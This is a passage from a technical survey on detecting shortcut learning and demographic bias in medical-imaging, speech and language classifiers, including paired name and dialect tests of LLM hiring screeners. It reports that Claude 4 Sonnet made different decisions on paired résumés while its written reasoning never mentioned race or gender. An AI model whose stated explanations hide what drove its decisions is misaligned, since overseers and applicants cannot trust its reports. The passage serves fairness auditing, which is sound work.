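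Even linear erasure has a cost when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that it must either destroy the linear evidence of disease or leave the attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The argument is short. Suppose that erasure succeeds within each diagnosis, so that all diseased patients have average features m₁ and all healthy ones m₀, whatever their attribute. If a share π₁ of patients with the attribute and π₀ of those without it are diseased, the average features of the two groups differ by

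$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Erasure over the whole population requires this to be zero. If the disease rates differ, m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear classifier can detect the disease. In X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung, He et al. found that LEACE left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Sharma's pairing avoids the conflict between erasure and disease detection by making the disease rates nearly equal.

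Erasure can still reduce a group gap. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, applied LEACE to CheXpert features from two foundation models, erasing sex, race and age together. They then trained small neural networks to detect disease, and measured underdiagnosis, the share of images with a finding that the classifier called normal. The gaps are in percentage points. Those for age compare each group with patients aged 60 to 80:

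| Gap in underdiagnosis | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Patients aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black compared with White patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age results are consistent with a shortcut in which the classifier uses youth as evidence of health and so misses disease in young patients. Erasure lowered AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02. It also reversed the BiomedCLIP gap for patients aged 80 or over, from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it. The change in the racial gap could be due to chance.

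The evidence is limited to three runs per model, and the researchers did not compare the effect with that of erasing shuffled demographics, so some of the change could have other causes. A nonlinear probe could also still predict sex almost perfectly from the RAD-DINO features, with an AUROC of 0.994.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that erasing age along with two heart conditions did not narrow AUROC gaps by sex or age. As the previous section explained, a uniform shift in a group's scores changes its error rates but not its AUROC. Removing such a shift can therefore even out missed diagnoses without changing the AUROC gaps.

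### Demographic shortcuts in Alzheimer's classification

An experimenter can also create a demographic correlation on purpose and observe what a network learns. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, using brain MRI scans to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from people with normal cognition. They first confirmed that networks could identify sex and race from the scans. In the dataset they used for the Alzheimer's task, F1 scores were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex, 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants.

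They then built two kinds of training and test sets. In the baseline sets, each sex or race had a similar share of the Alzheimer's and normal cases in training and testing. In the biased sets, one sex or race made up most of the Alzheimer's cases in training and the other made up most of the normal ones. The test set reversed this pattern. The overall proportion of Alzheimer's cases stayed the same, so a drop in performance would point to a demographic shortcut.

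Performance fell clearly on the sex-biased sets, more for Alzheimer's cases than for normal ones. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. Performance fell less on the race-biased sets. The dataset had only 85 Black participants, which limited how biased the researchers could make the training data.

To locate the shortcut, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and ranked the regions of the brain by importance. They then checked whether the regions that gained importance under biased training were the same ones that networks use to identify sex or race:

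| Experiment | Rank correlation, ResNet50 | Rank correlation, SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first biased set | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second biased set | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations are partly an artifact of the method, because the researchers subtracted the same baseline ranking to calculate both changes in importance. A permutation test that accounted for this found a significant result in only three of the six cases, so the drop in performance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the brain-region results are. The experiment shows that these networks learn a demographic shortcut when the data strongly favor one. But ordinary clinical datasets are usually less lopsided, and the reversed test set makes the harm as large as possible.

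### When using age or sex is legitimate

Using age or sex is not always a fault in a classifier. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that ignoring such differences can make a diagnosis worse. Sharma's test does not show whether using age is justified, because it counts a loss as a shortcut if the classifier gained from the association between age and disease in the dataset, even if that association also holds among the patients the classifier will serve.

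Cataract is strongly related to age in ODIR-5K. Erasing age and sex lowered the classifiers' AUROC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012, and this loss disappeared in age-matched pairs. Sharma describes cataract as a disease without a shortcut, although the same pattern counts as a shortcut for glaucoma.

Whether using age is legitimate depends first on whether the association holds, at about the same strength, where the classifier is used. In PAPILA, about 6.5% of eyes from patients under 60 have glaucoma, compared with about 45% from those aged 70 or over. A classifier that learned these rates would multiply the odds of glaucoma by about 12 for an older patient with the same signs in the eye. Suppose that the true rates at a clinic are 2% and 8%. The correct multiplier there is about 4, so the classifier would overstate older patients' odds almost threefold. Age is real evidence of glaucoma at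 that clinic, but the classifier gives it too much weight. (For similar reasons, a classifier that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, as a later section explains.)

How people use the score also matters. A doctor who knows that the patient is 75 may already suspect glaucoma. If the patient's age has also raised the score, the doctor will count age twice. A score based only on visible signs of disease would be more useful to that doctor, while a screening program that acts on the score alone might do better with age included.

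Even a correct association can harm patients who don't fit it. A classifier that treats youth as evidence of health may be more accurate on average and still miss more disease in the young, as in Askari and Golnari's results. Brown and colleagues account for this trade-off by defining a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to decide how much improvement is enough. Doctors and patients need to be involved in that decision because it depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

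Using race as evidence is harder to justify than using age. Brown et al. and Gichoya et al. treat race as a social category rather than a biological one. A link between race and disease in hospital records may reflect who received care or a correct diagnosis, so a classifier that learns this link can repeat those inequalities. Where race is a proxy for something medically relevant, such as another illness, recording that factor directly would give the classifier better evidence.

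## Testing by changing the input

Most of the tests in the previous section require a model's internal features, its training data or patients' recorded ages and sexes. An auditor who can only submit cases and read the results can still test whether the model relies on a feature by submitting each case twice, with that feature changed the second time. If the output changes consistently, the feature, or something that changed along with it, affected the prediction.

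### The paired test

The auditor prepares two versions of each of n cases, A and B, which differ only in the suspected feature. From the scores s and the decisions ŷ, the auditor calculates two figures:

$$\text{mean difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[s(x_i^A) - s(x_i^B)\right] \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i^A) \neq \hat{y}(x_i^B)\right]$$

If the classifier gives only yes-or-no decisions, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The mean difference is then the difference in the rate of yes decisions between the two versions of the input.

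A paired test can distinguish between the two rules in the first section's worked example, which decisions about real people could not do. Changing the attribute flips every decision under the attribute rule and none under the evidence rule. The auditor does not need group labels for real people, because the auditor writes the attribute into each input. The auditor does not need true outcomes either, because the test compares the two decisions with each other.

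Labor economists have long used this design to test employers, by sending them fictitious applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 large language models, which are networks that process and generate text. Each model received a job posting and a fictitious applicant's profile, and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively White or distinctively Black. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023:

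| Decisions for the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both names | 22,628 | 94.2% |
| Yes only for the White-sounding name | 953 | 4.0% |
| Yes only for the Black-sounding name | 443 | 1.8% |
| All pairs | 24,024 | 100% |

Of the 24,024 pairs, 953 flipped in favor of White-sounding names and 443 in favor of Black-sounding names. The flip rate is therefore 5.8%, and the mean difference is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of White-sounding names. Auditors should report both figures, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the mean difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed its decision in 15% of pairs but had a mean difference of only 3.0 points, in favor of Black-sounding names. McNemar's test, the usual check for chance, uses only the pairs with different decisions and checks whether they split evenly. A split of 953 to 443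 is far too uneven to be due to chance.

A flip rate alone does not show bias, because many language models choose their answers partly at random. If a model accepts a certain résumé 80% of the time, two identical submissions will get different answers 32% of the time. *Instability Floors* (2026) advises auditors to report each flip rate beside this background noise, and to treat a flip rate within the noise as uninformative, not as evidence of no effect. It also recommends testing with the deployed system's settings. Gao and colleagues set each model to always give its most likely answer and switched off hidden reasoning where models had it. This removed most of the noise, but a screener with other settings might behave differently.

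### Why pairs need fewer cases

When an auditor compares two groups of real applicants, most of the variation in decisions comes from differences in their qualifications. In a pair, the qualifications are identical and cancel out. For yes-or-no decisions with flip rate f and mean difference Δ, the standard error of the mean difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{f - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is 0.15 points, so the margin is about ±0.3 points.

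Suppose a screener accepts half of all applicants and favors one kind of name by 2 percentage points. An auditor comparing separate groups would need about 9,800 applicants in each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, according to the sample-size formula from the section on measuring errors. If the auditor instead tested each résumé with both kinds of name, and the flip rate was 5.8%, about 1,130 résumés would be enough. The separate groups would also have to be equally qualified on average, which real applicants seldom are.

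The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used each job posting in four pairs, so they resampled whole postings to calculate their intervals. An auditor of X-rays should likewise resample whole patients.

### Names on résumés, with and without context

In the study by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names. Of the 13 other models, released between 2024 and April 2026, nine favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favored women. The researchers suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend.

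The measured bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names and pronouns on real résumés and told models, in four different wordings, not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. There were also smaller gaps in favor of women.

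Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase in Meta's text like "from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged the models to favor minorities.

The short prompt's leniency may be part of the explanation. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates under the short prompt and 40% under the realistic one. A screener that accepts almost everyone has few candidates near its threshold, so even a real shift in its judgment changes few decisions. An auditor who has the scores can avoid this problem by comparing them directly.

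Reading a model's explanations can't replace the paired test. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on the two versions of 63 résumés, yet race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning.

### Dialect

A writer's dialect can also reveal race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real". They had 12 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, judge the writers without any mention of race.

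The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. These figures combine results from the translated pairs and from unrelated tweets in each dialect. The unrelated tweets are more realistic, but differences in topic can affect the result. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, so an audit that named the race would have missed the problem.

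Newer models still show dialect bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone and rated their writers as less hireable. The difference in hireability was significant for 14 models. The pattern was less uniform across models when names conveyed race. A model that passes a name test, or even favors Black-sounding names, may therefore still penalize a dialect that many Black Americans use.

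Dialect bias can also depend on whether a system rates applicants separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models favored standard English when they rated each tweet separately, and generally favored it more when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger when the tweets were rated together. Systems that rank applicants against each other may therefore show more dialect bias than systems that score them individually, although real applicants differ in much more than dialect, which may dilute the effect.

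The dialect pairs are not perfectly matched. Annotators wrote the standard English versions, which may be tidier or more formal than the original tweets. That difference could explain part of a gap in professional tone, but it is less likely to explain the negative stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not account for the stereotypes.

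### Masking, pasting and generating images

With images, an auditor can cover the region that contains the real evidence. If a pneumonia classifier still separates sick patients from healthy ones when a black rectangle hides the lungs, it can use something else in the picture. The auditor can also cover everything except the lungs, and if performance then drops sharply, the classifier probably depended on the surroundings.

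Results from covering part of a chest X-ray need careful interpretation. A mask that follows the edge of the lungs reveals their shape, so a plain rectangle is safer. Disease can also leave real signs outside the covered region. A classifier that has never processed a blacked-out image may respond to the blackness itself, so the auditor should also cover an irrelevant region of the same size and compare the two effects.

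Adding or removing a suspected artifact is a more specific test. To find out whether a skin cancer classifier relies on rulers, an auditor can paste a ruler beside benign moles and erase the rulers from photographs of malignant ones. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. *Patch Shortcuts* applies a similar test to a driving-scene classifier and measures how much a suspected patch lowers its performance.

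COVID-19 classifiers are the best-known case of such shortcuts. Researchers had reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that these networks relied on confounding features and failed at new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists side markers, annotations and image borders among those features. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data do not rule out a shortcut, because another hospital's images may contain the same one.

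*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes how researchers used generative networks for part of their evidence of shortcuts. A generative network can learn to turn an X-ray of a healthy patient into one that resembles the COVID-19 images in a dataset. If the altered version has a different side marker, then markers probably differ between the two sets of images, and a classifier could use them as a shortcut. To show that a classifier does so, the auditor still has to change the marker alone and submit the image again.

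### Editing sound

In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) edited recordings to test two detectors of machine-generated speech, a neural network and an older statistical model. In one set of tests, they trained the detectors on unedited recordings, then edited only the fake or only the real recordings in the test set. The figures are equal error rates, meaning the percentage of errors at the threshold where a detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fakes.

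| Edit | Statistical model, fakes edited | Statistical model, real speech edited | Neural network, fakes edited | Neural network, real speech edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 4.0 | 61.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Added noise | 21.1 | 32.3 | 1.1 | 13.3 |
| Equalized loudness | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Blanked non-speech | 1.8 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

When pauses and other parts without speech were blanked, the statistical model was wrong 87% of the time on real recordings and right 98% of the time on fakes. The model therefore seems to treat blank pauses as a sign of a fake. Blanking hardly affected the neural network, but adding noise to real recordings raised its error rate considerably.

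The researchers also planted shortcuts by adding noise to one class during training. Both detectors had error rates below 0.3% when the same class had noise in testing, and above 99% when the noise was moved to the other class. This shows how readily a detector learns a shortcut in training, but not what a detector trained on ordinary recordings relies on.

### Objections to paired tests

An edit may change more than the auditor intends. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. On 300 résumés, the researchers varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded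 wording raised the estimates in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles, while a male name, title and pronouns raised them in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

Even swapping only a name can change the result for reasons unrelated to race or sex, such as how many tokens the model splits the name into. Testers can control for this with a baseline edit, such as replacing one White-sounding name with another. *Compared to What?* (2026) provides a bootstrap test of whether the targeted edit flips more answers than the baseline edit does.

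Unintended changes are harder to rule out in generated images. Most men in CelebA have dark hair, so a network that has learned to make women look like men may also darken their hair. The hair classifier would then correctly change its prediction, and the auditor would mistake this for a demographic shortcut. A person can at least see that the hair is darker. But nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal race, so nobody can check by eye that a generator has changed those features without altering the signs of disease.

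Edited inputs may also look unlike real data. A résumé with a woman's name and a fraternity membership is unusual, and the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary applicants. Auditors can remove such combinations, or train a separate classifier to tell edited inputs from real ones. If that classifier can easily tell them apart, the edits need more work.

Another problem is that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. Using many names per group, as Keita and colleagues did, prevents a few unusual names from driving the result, but doesn't help if the whole group of names suggests a lower income. Karvonen and Marks instead removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored candidates from two historically Black colleges over candidates from two mostly White ones. Colleges differ in prestige too, but the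 gap shrank greatly when the researchers used unrelated text to find a direction for race in the models' activations and then erased it. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

A cue can also fail to convey the intended group. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the group in each résumé, the models recognized the Black versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time. For the White versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test that compares the two versions is therefore comparing a clear racial signal with almost none.

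Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A paired test seems to assume that sex is a separate trait that an auditor can change while keeping everything else about the person the same. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the roles and expectations attached to being a woman, are part of what makes sex a social category. If so, "the same person with a different sex" is not a well-defined comparison. The argument also extends to race.

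Auditors can answer this objection by making a narrower claim. Swapping names measures the effect of names, which is well defined whatever race is. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) takes this approach, using racial labels only as shorthand for the signals that names carry. The narrow finding is often enough, since an employer can hardly defend rejecting a résumé because of the name on it. But the objection still limits what auditors can conclude. The test cannot determine whether a response to dialect, a college or a women's sports team counts as discrimination, because that depends on what those things mean socially.

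Some traits can't be edited convincingly. Sahidullah and colleagues considered it infeasible to change a speaker's gender or country in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, so they varied which recordings they compared. The equal error rate was 0.69% when the two speakers in non-matching pairs differed in gender and country, and 2.63% when they shared both. This approach avoids artificial inputs, but it requires group labels for real people.

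A null result applies only to the cue, prompt and output that the auditor tested. A résumé screener that ignores names may still respond to dialect or college, and a gap that is absent with a short prompt may appear with a realistic one. A screener may also reject more women because it penalizes career breaks, and swapping names on the same résumé would not reveal this. Finding that pattern requires data on real applicants or a search for cues that nobody thought to change.

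## Searching for shortcuts nobody listed

An auditor who has no suspect to test can start from the classifier's mistakes. In the first section's worked example, all of the attribute rule's false positives have the attribute and all of its false negatives lack it, so someone looking through the errors might notice the pattern without any group labels. This works only because the data contain exceptions. If the attribute had matched the label in every case, the rule would have made no errors to look through. (A later section covers a proof that discovery needs some outside information.)

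In this section, a group is all the cases that share an attribute value. A candidate group is a set of similar cases that a search has found, before anyone knows what they have in common.

### Chest drains and hidden stratification

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

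Most patients without a drain have not been treated yet, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for this problem, in which a labeled category contains unlabeled subsets and the classifier does much worse on some of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. In the same study, a hip fracture network caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure in newer models that process images and text, where the hidden subset is a whole diagnosis.

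Reviewing errors by hand requires only the inputs, the predictions and the correct labels, but it depends heavily on the reviewer. Someone who had never seen a chest drain might not have noticed that drains were missing. A reviewer can also overlook a subset that is rare but dangerous.

### Clustering a network's features

Software can do some of the sorting first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, an algorithm that groups similar cases into a chosen number of clusters, on the network's internal features for all the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate the known subsets. Metal hardware, for example, appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. The radiologist had already found the drains by hand, so the experiment shows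 only that clustering could have pointed to them.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why clustering features can work. A network's final layer bases its decision entirely on the features. If two subsets of a category had the same distribution of features, the network would have to err equally often on both. A subset with a higher error rate must therefore look at least somewhat different in the features, and a larger gap means a clearer separation. Their method, GEORGE, uses this as follows:

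1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the features just before its final layer.
2. Compress the features to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the cases with each correct label separately, choosing the number of clusters that gives the cleanest separation.
4. Divide the clusters further to catch small subsets, and discard divisions that look like noise.

The last step matters because standard clustering often missed small subsets, and these frequently had the most errors.

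The output is a cluster number for every case, which an auditor can use in place of a group label to estimate worst-group accuracy. Over four image tasks, the accuracy in the worst cluster was, on average, less than half as far from the true worst-subset accuracy as the overall accuracy was. If overall accuracy were 95% and the true worst figure 65%, an estimate of that quality would be less than 15 points off. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it well. (GEORGE also retrains the network on these guessed groups, which a later section covers.)

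An auditor can't tell from a cluster number what the cases share. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings that place images and text in the same space. It groups cases that are similar in both content and errors, then generates a candidate description of each group in words. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it. A person still has to check the description against the images and decide whether the errors come from a shortcut, harder cases or wrong labels.

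### Clustering heat maps

Another approach is to group images by the parts that influenced the prediction. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which needs access to the network's internals. It first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heat map for each image. This method divides the score for a category among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. SpRAy then shrinks and clusters the heat maps for many images of one category, and a person inspects typical examples from each cluster.

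The best-known discovery concerned a classifier that seemed good at recognizing horses. In some clusters, the heat maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph instead of the horse. Many of the horse pictures came from the same source and carried its tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse.

A tag in a fixed position is close to an ideal case for clustering. Clustering will be less useful for a cue spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise, because the cue leaves no distinctive spot on the map. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy also has trouble with very small groups. The clusters show that a network has several strategies but not which of them are shortcuts, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for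 Auditing Vision Model*.

### Mapping a suspected attribute

An auditor who suspects a particular attribute but doesn't know where it appears in the image can compare heat maps from different networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this called OSCAR, which uses three networks: the one being audited, a reference network trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute, and a network trained to recognize the attribute itself.

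OSCAR divides the heat maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image, and takes the median rank over all test images. This gives one ranking per network. It then calculates a partial correlation:

$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\ e_{\text{attribute}})$$

Each e is what remains of that network's ranking after a linear regression on the reference network's ranking. If ρ is high, the audited network and the attribute network favor the same regions more than the task explains. The regions that contribute most to ρ map the suspected shortcut.

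The researchers tested OSCAR on networks they had trained on biased data to encourage a shortcut. In one CelebA training set, only 25 of 5,000 blond people were men and only 25 of 5,000 non-blond people were women. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 on CelebA, 0.76 to 0.92 for pleural effusion and sex on CheXpert, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain scans. OSCAR's p-values are probably too small, because they come from shuffling the regions, and neighboring regions tend to have similar importance. Better evidence is that the correlation fell toward zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA as the researchers added exceptions to the shortcut to the training sets. On CelebA, a linear probe's AUROC for gender hardly changed, at 0.98 with the most biased training set and 0.97 with the balanced one.

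Averaging over all images can hide a shortcut that the network uses in only some of them. The 2026 method by Achara and colleagues calculates a map of shortcut regions and a map of task regions for each image, then groups the pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. In one CelebA pattern, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, although its overall error rate was about 13%. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people. The patterns also helped predict errors in new images, where the 20% with the riskiest patterns contained well over 20% of the errors.

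It is less clear that the highlighted regions contain the shortcut. If they did, covering them should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. The researchers covered the regions marked by each pattern's maps, using five datasets and two kinds of network, and the gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations. In one of those three, covering random regions worked about as well. Suppressing the shortcut regions inside the network while amplifying the task regions narrowed the average gap in all ten, though by only 0.1 points in one. Some of that improvement may come from the amplification. The maps are therefore good for choosing which images to inspect, but they are weak evidence of what the network relies on.

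### Finding directions without names

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a network's features for directions that lead it to the same answer in different categories. For each category, it collects held-out cases that the network correctly assigns to that category and cases from other categories that the network wrongly assigns to it. Whatever the two groups have in common may be a shortcut. For example, if a network labels both waterbirds and some landbirds "waterbird", the shared feature could be a water background.

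The method then learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each case's features v onto them:

$$s = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

Training adjusts A until the final layer gives the same answer from s as it gave for the case, while keeping s close to v. The researchers then retrain the final layer so that it no longer gets the right answer from s alone.

ShortcutProbe used group labels only to measure the results, not to train or select the networks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, where the groups combine race, sex and diagnosis. But in a CheXpert experiment, retraining with random directions also beat retraining with none, so a better score does not prove that the method found a real shortcut. The directions are also unnamed. An auditor could guess what one represents from the images with the largest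 projections, but would not know whether the network had relied on race, a scanner or something else. ShortcutProbe is therefore more useful for repairing a classifier than for explaining its failures.

### Proposing and testing text patterns with UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a more complete search for text classifiers. It puts each suspected shortcut into words and then tests whether the classifier relies on it:

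1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
2. The system removes duplicates, while a language model checks that the code matches the description and sends faulty code back for repair.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that accompany a particular label more often than chance would explain, first in one part of the data and then in another.
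4. The system takes cases where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The last step is the paired test from the previous section, with automatically written edits. The system averages the change in the classifier's probability for the label that accompanies the pattern. A pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers that probability by more than a set minimum and the drop is statistically significant. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 left the correct label unchanged.

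Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language networks whose shortcuts other researchers had already studied. Both networks did natural language inference, labeling a second sentence "follows", "contradicts" or "neither" relative to a first. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after step 2. UNMASK kept the ten that scored best in step 3 and confirmed nine of them on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

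| Pattern | Label it accompanies | Odds ratio | Drop in probability (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Follows | 3.2 | 13.2 | Both |
| High ratio of shared to total words | Follows | 3.1 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.6 | 8.6 | Both |
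| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

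These include the best-known shortcuts for the task, shared words and negation, which is a good sign that the search works. Some of the patterns overlap heavily, so there are fewer than ten separate shortcuts. The drop of 7.4 points in the last row is close to the drop for negation, but the pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few cases to reach statistical significance. That makes the row weak evidence for the researchers' claim that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the classifier.

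Movie reviews provide stronger evidence for the same point. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" had odds ratios of about 5, yet removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's average probabilities by less than one percentage point. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 word patterns it could test in the reviews, although this was a single training run.

The researchers also used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not. UNMASK again selected ten patterns and confirmed all ten on both networks. Six contain words for religion, race or sexual orientation, and together they cover six of the eight identities the annotators recorded. The search missed "male" and "female", so an auditor relying on it could have overlooked a shortcut based on sex.

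To test whether the patterns were useful, Ravuru and Srivastava used them as group labels for retraining BERT's final layer. They compared the result with cheaper ways of choosing patterns:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Ten single words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| Language model's proposals, unchecked | 65.1% |
| Single words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% |
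| UNMASK | 71.8% |

RoBERTa reached 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for BERT in an earlier study that used hand-labeled groups. Automatic patterns can therefore apparently replace demographic annotation in retraining, but calculating these figures still required the annotators' identity labels. UNMASK's advantage also depended on the repair method. With one alternative, it reached 66.0%, while single words reached 69.3%. ShortcutProbe's final-layer retraining reached 79.9% on the same dataset, although differences in training and data splits make results from separate papers hard to compare.

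UNMASK cannot determine whether a pattern is legitimate evidence. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any pattern. But an insult is often the reason a comment is toxic, so a good classifier should respond to it. Ravuru and Srivastava treat sentiment words as real evidence of sentiment, and the same argument applies to insults. The edits also usually removed several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern.

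The search is limited to patterns that fit in a line of code. It would probably miss the dialect bias described in the previous section, as well as shortcuts based on topic or tone.

### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

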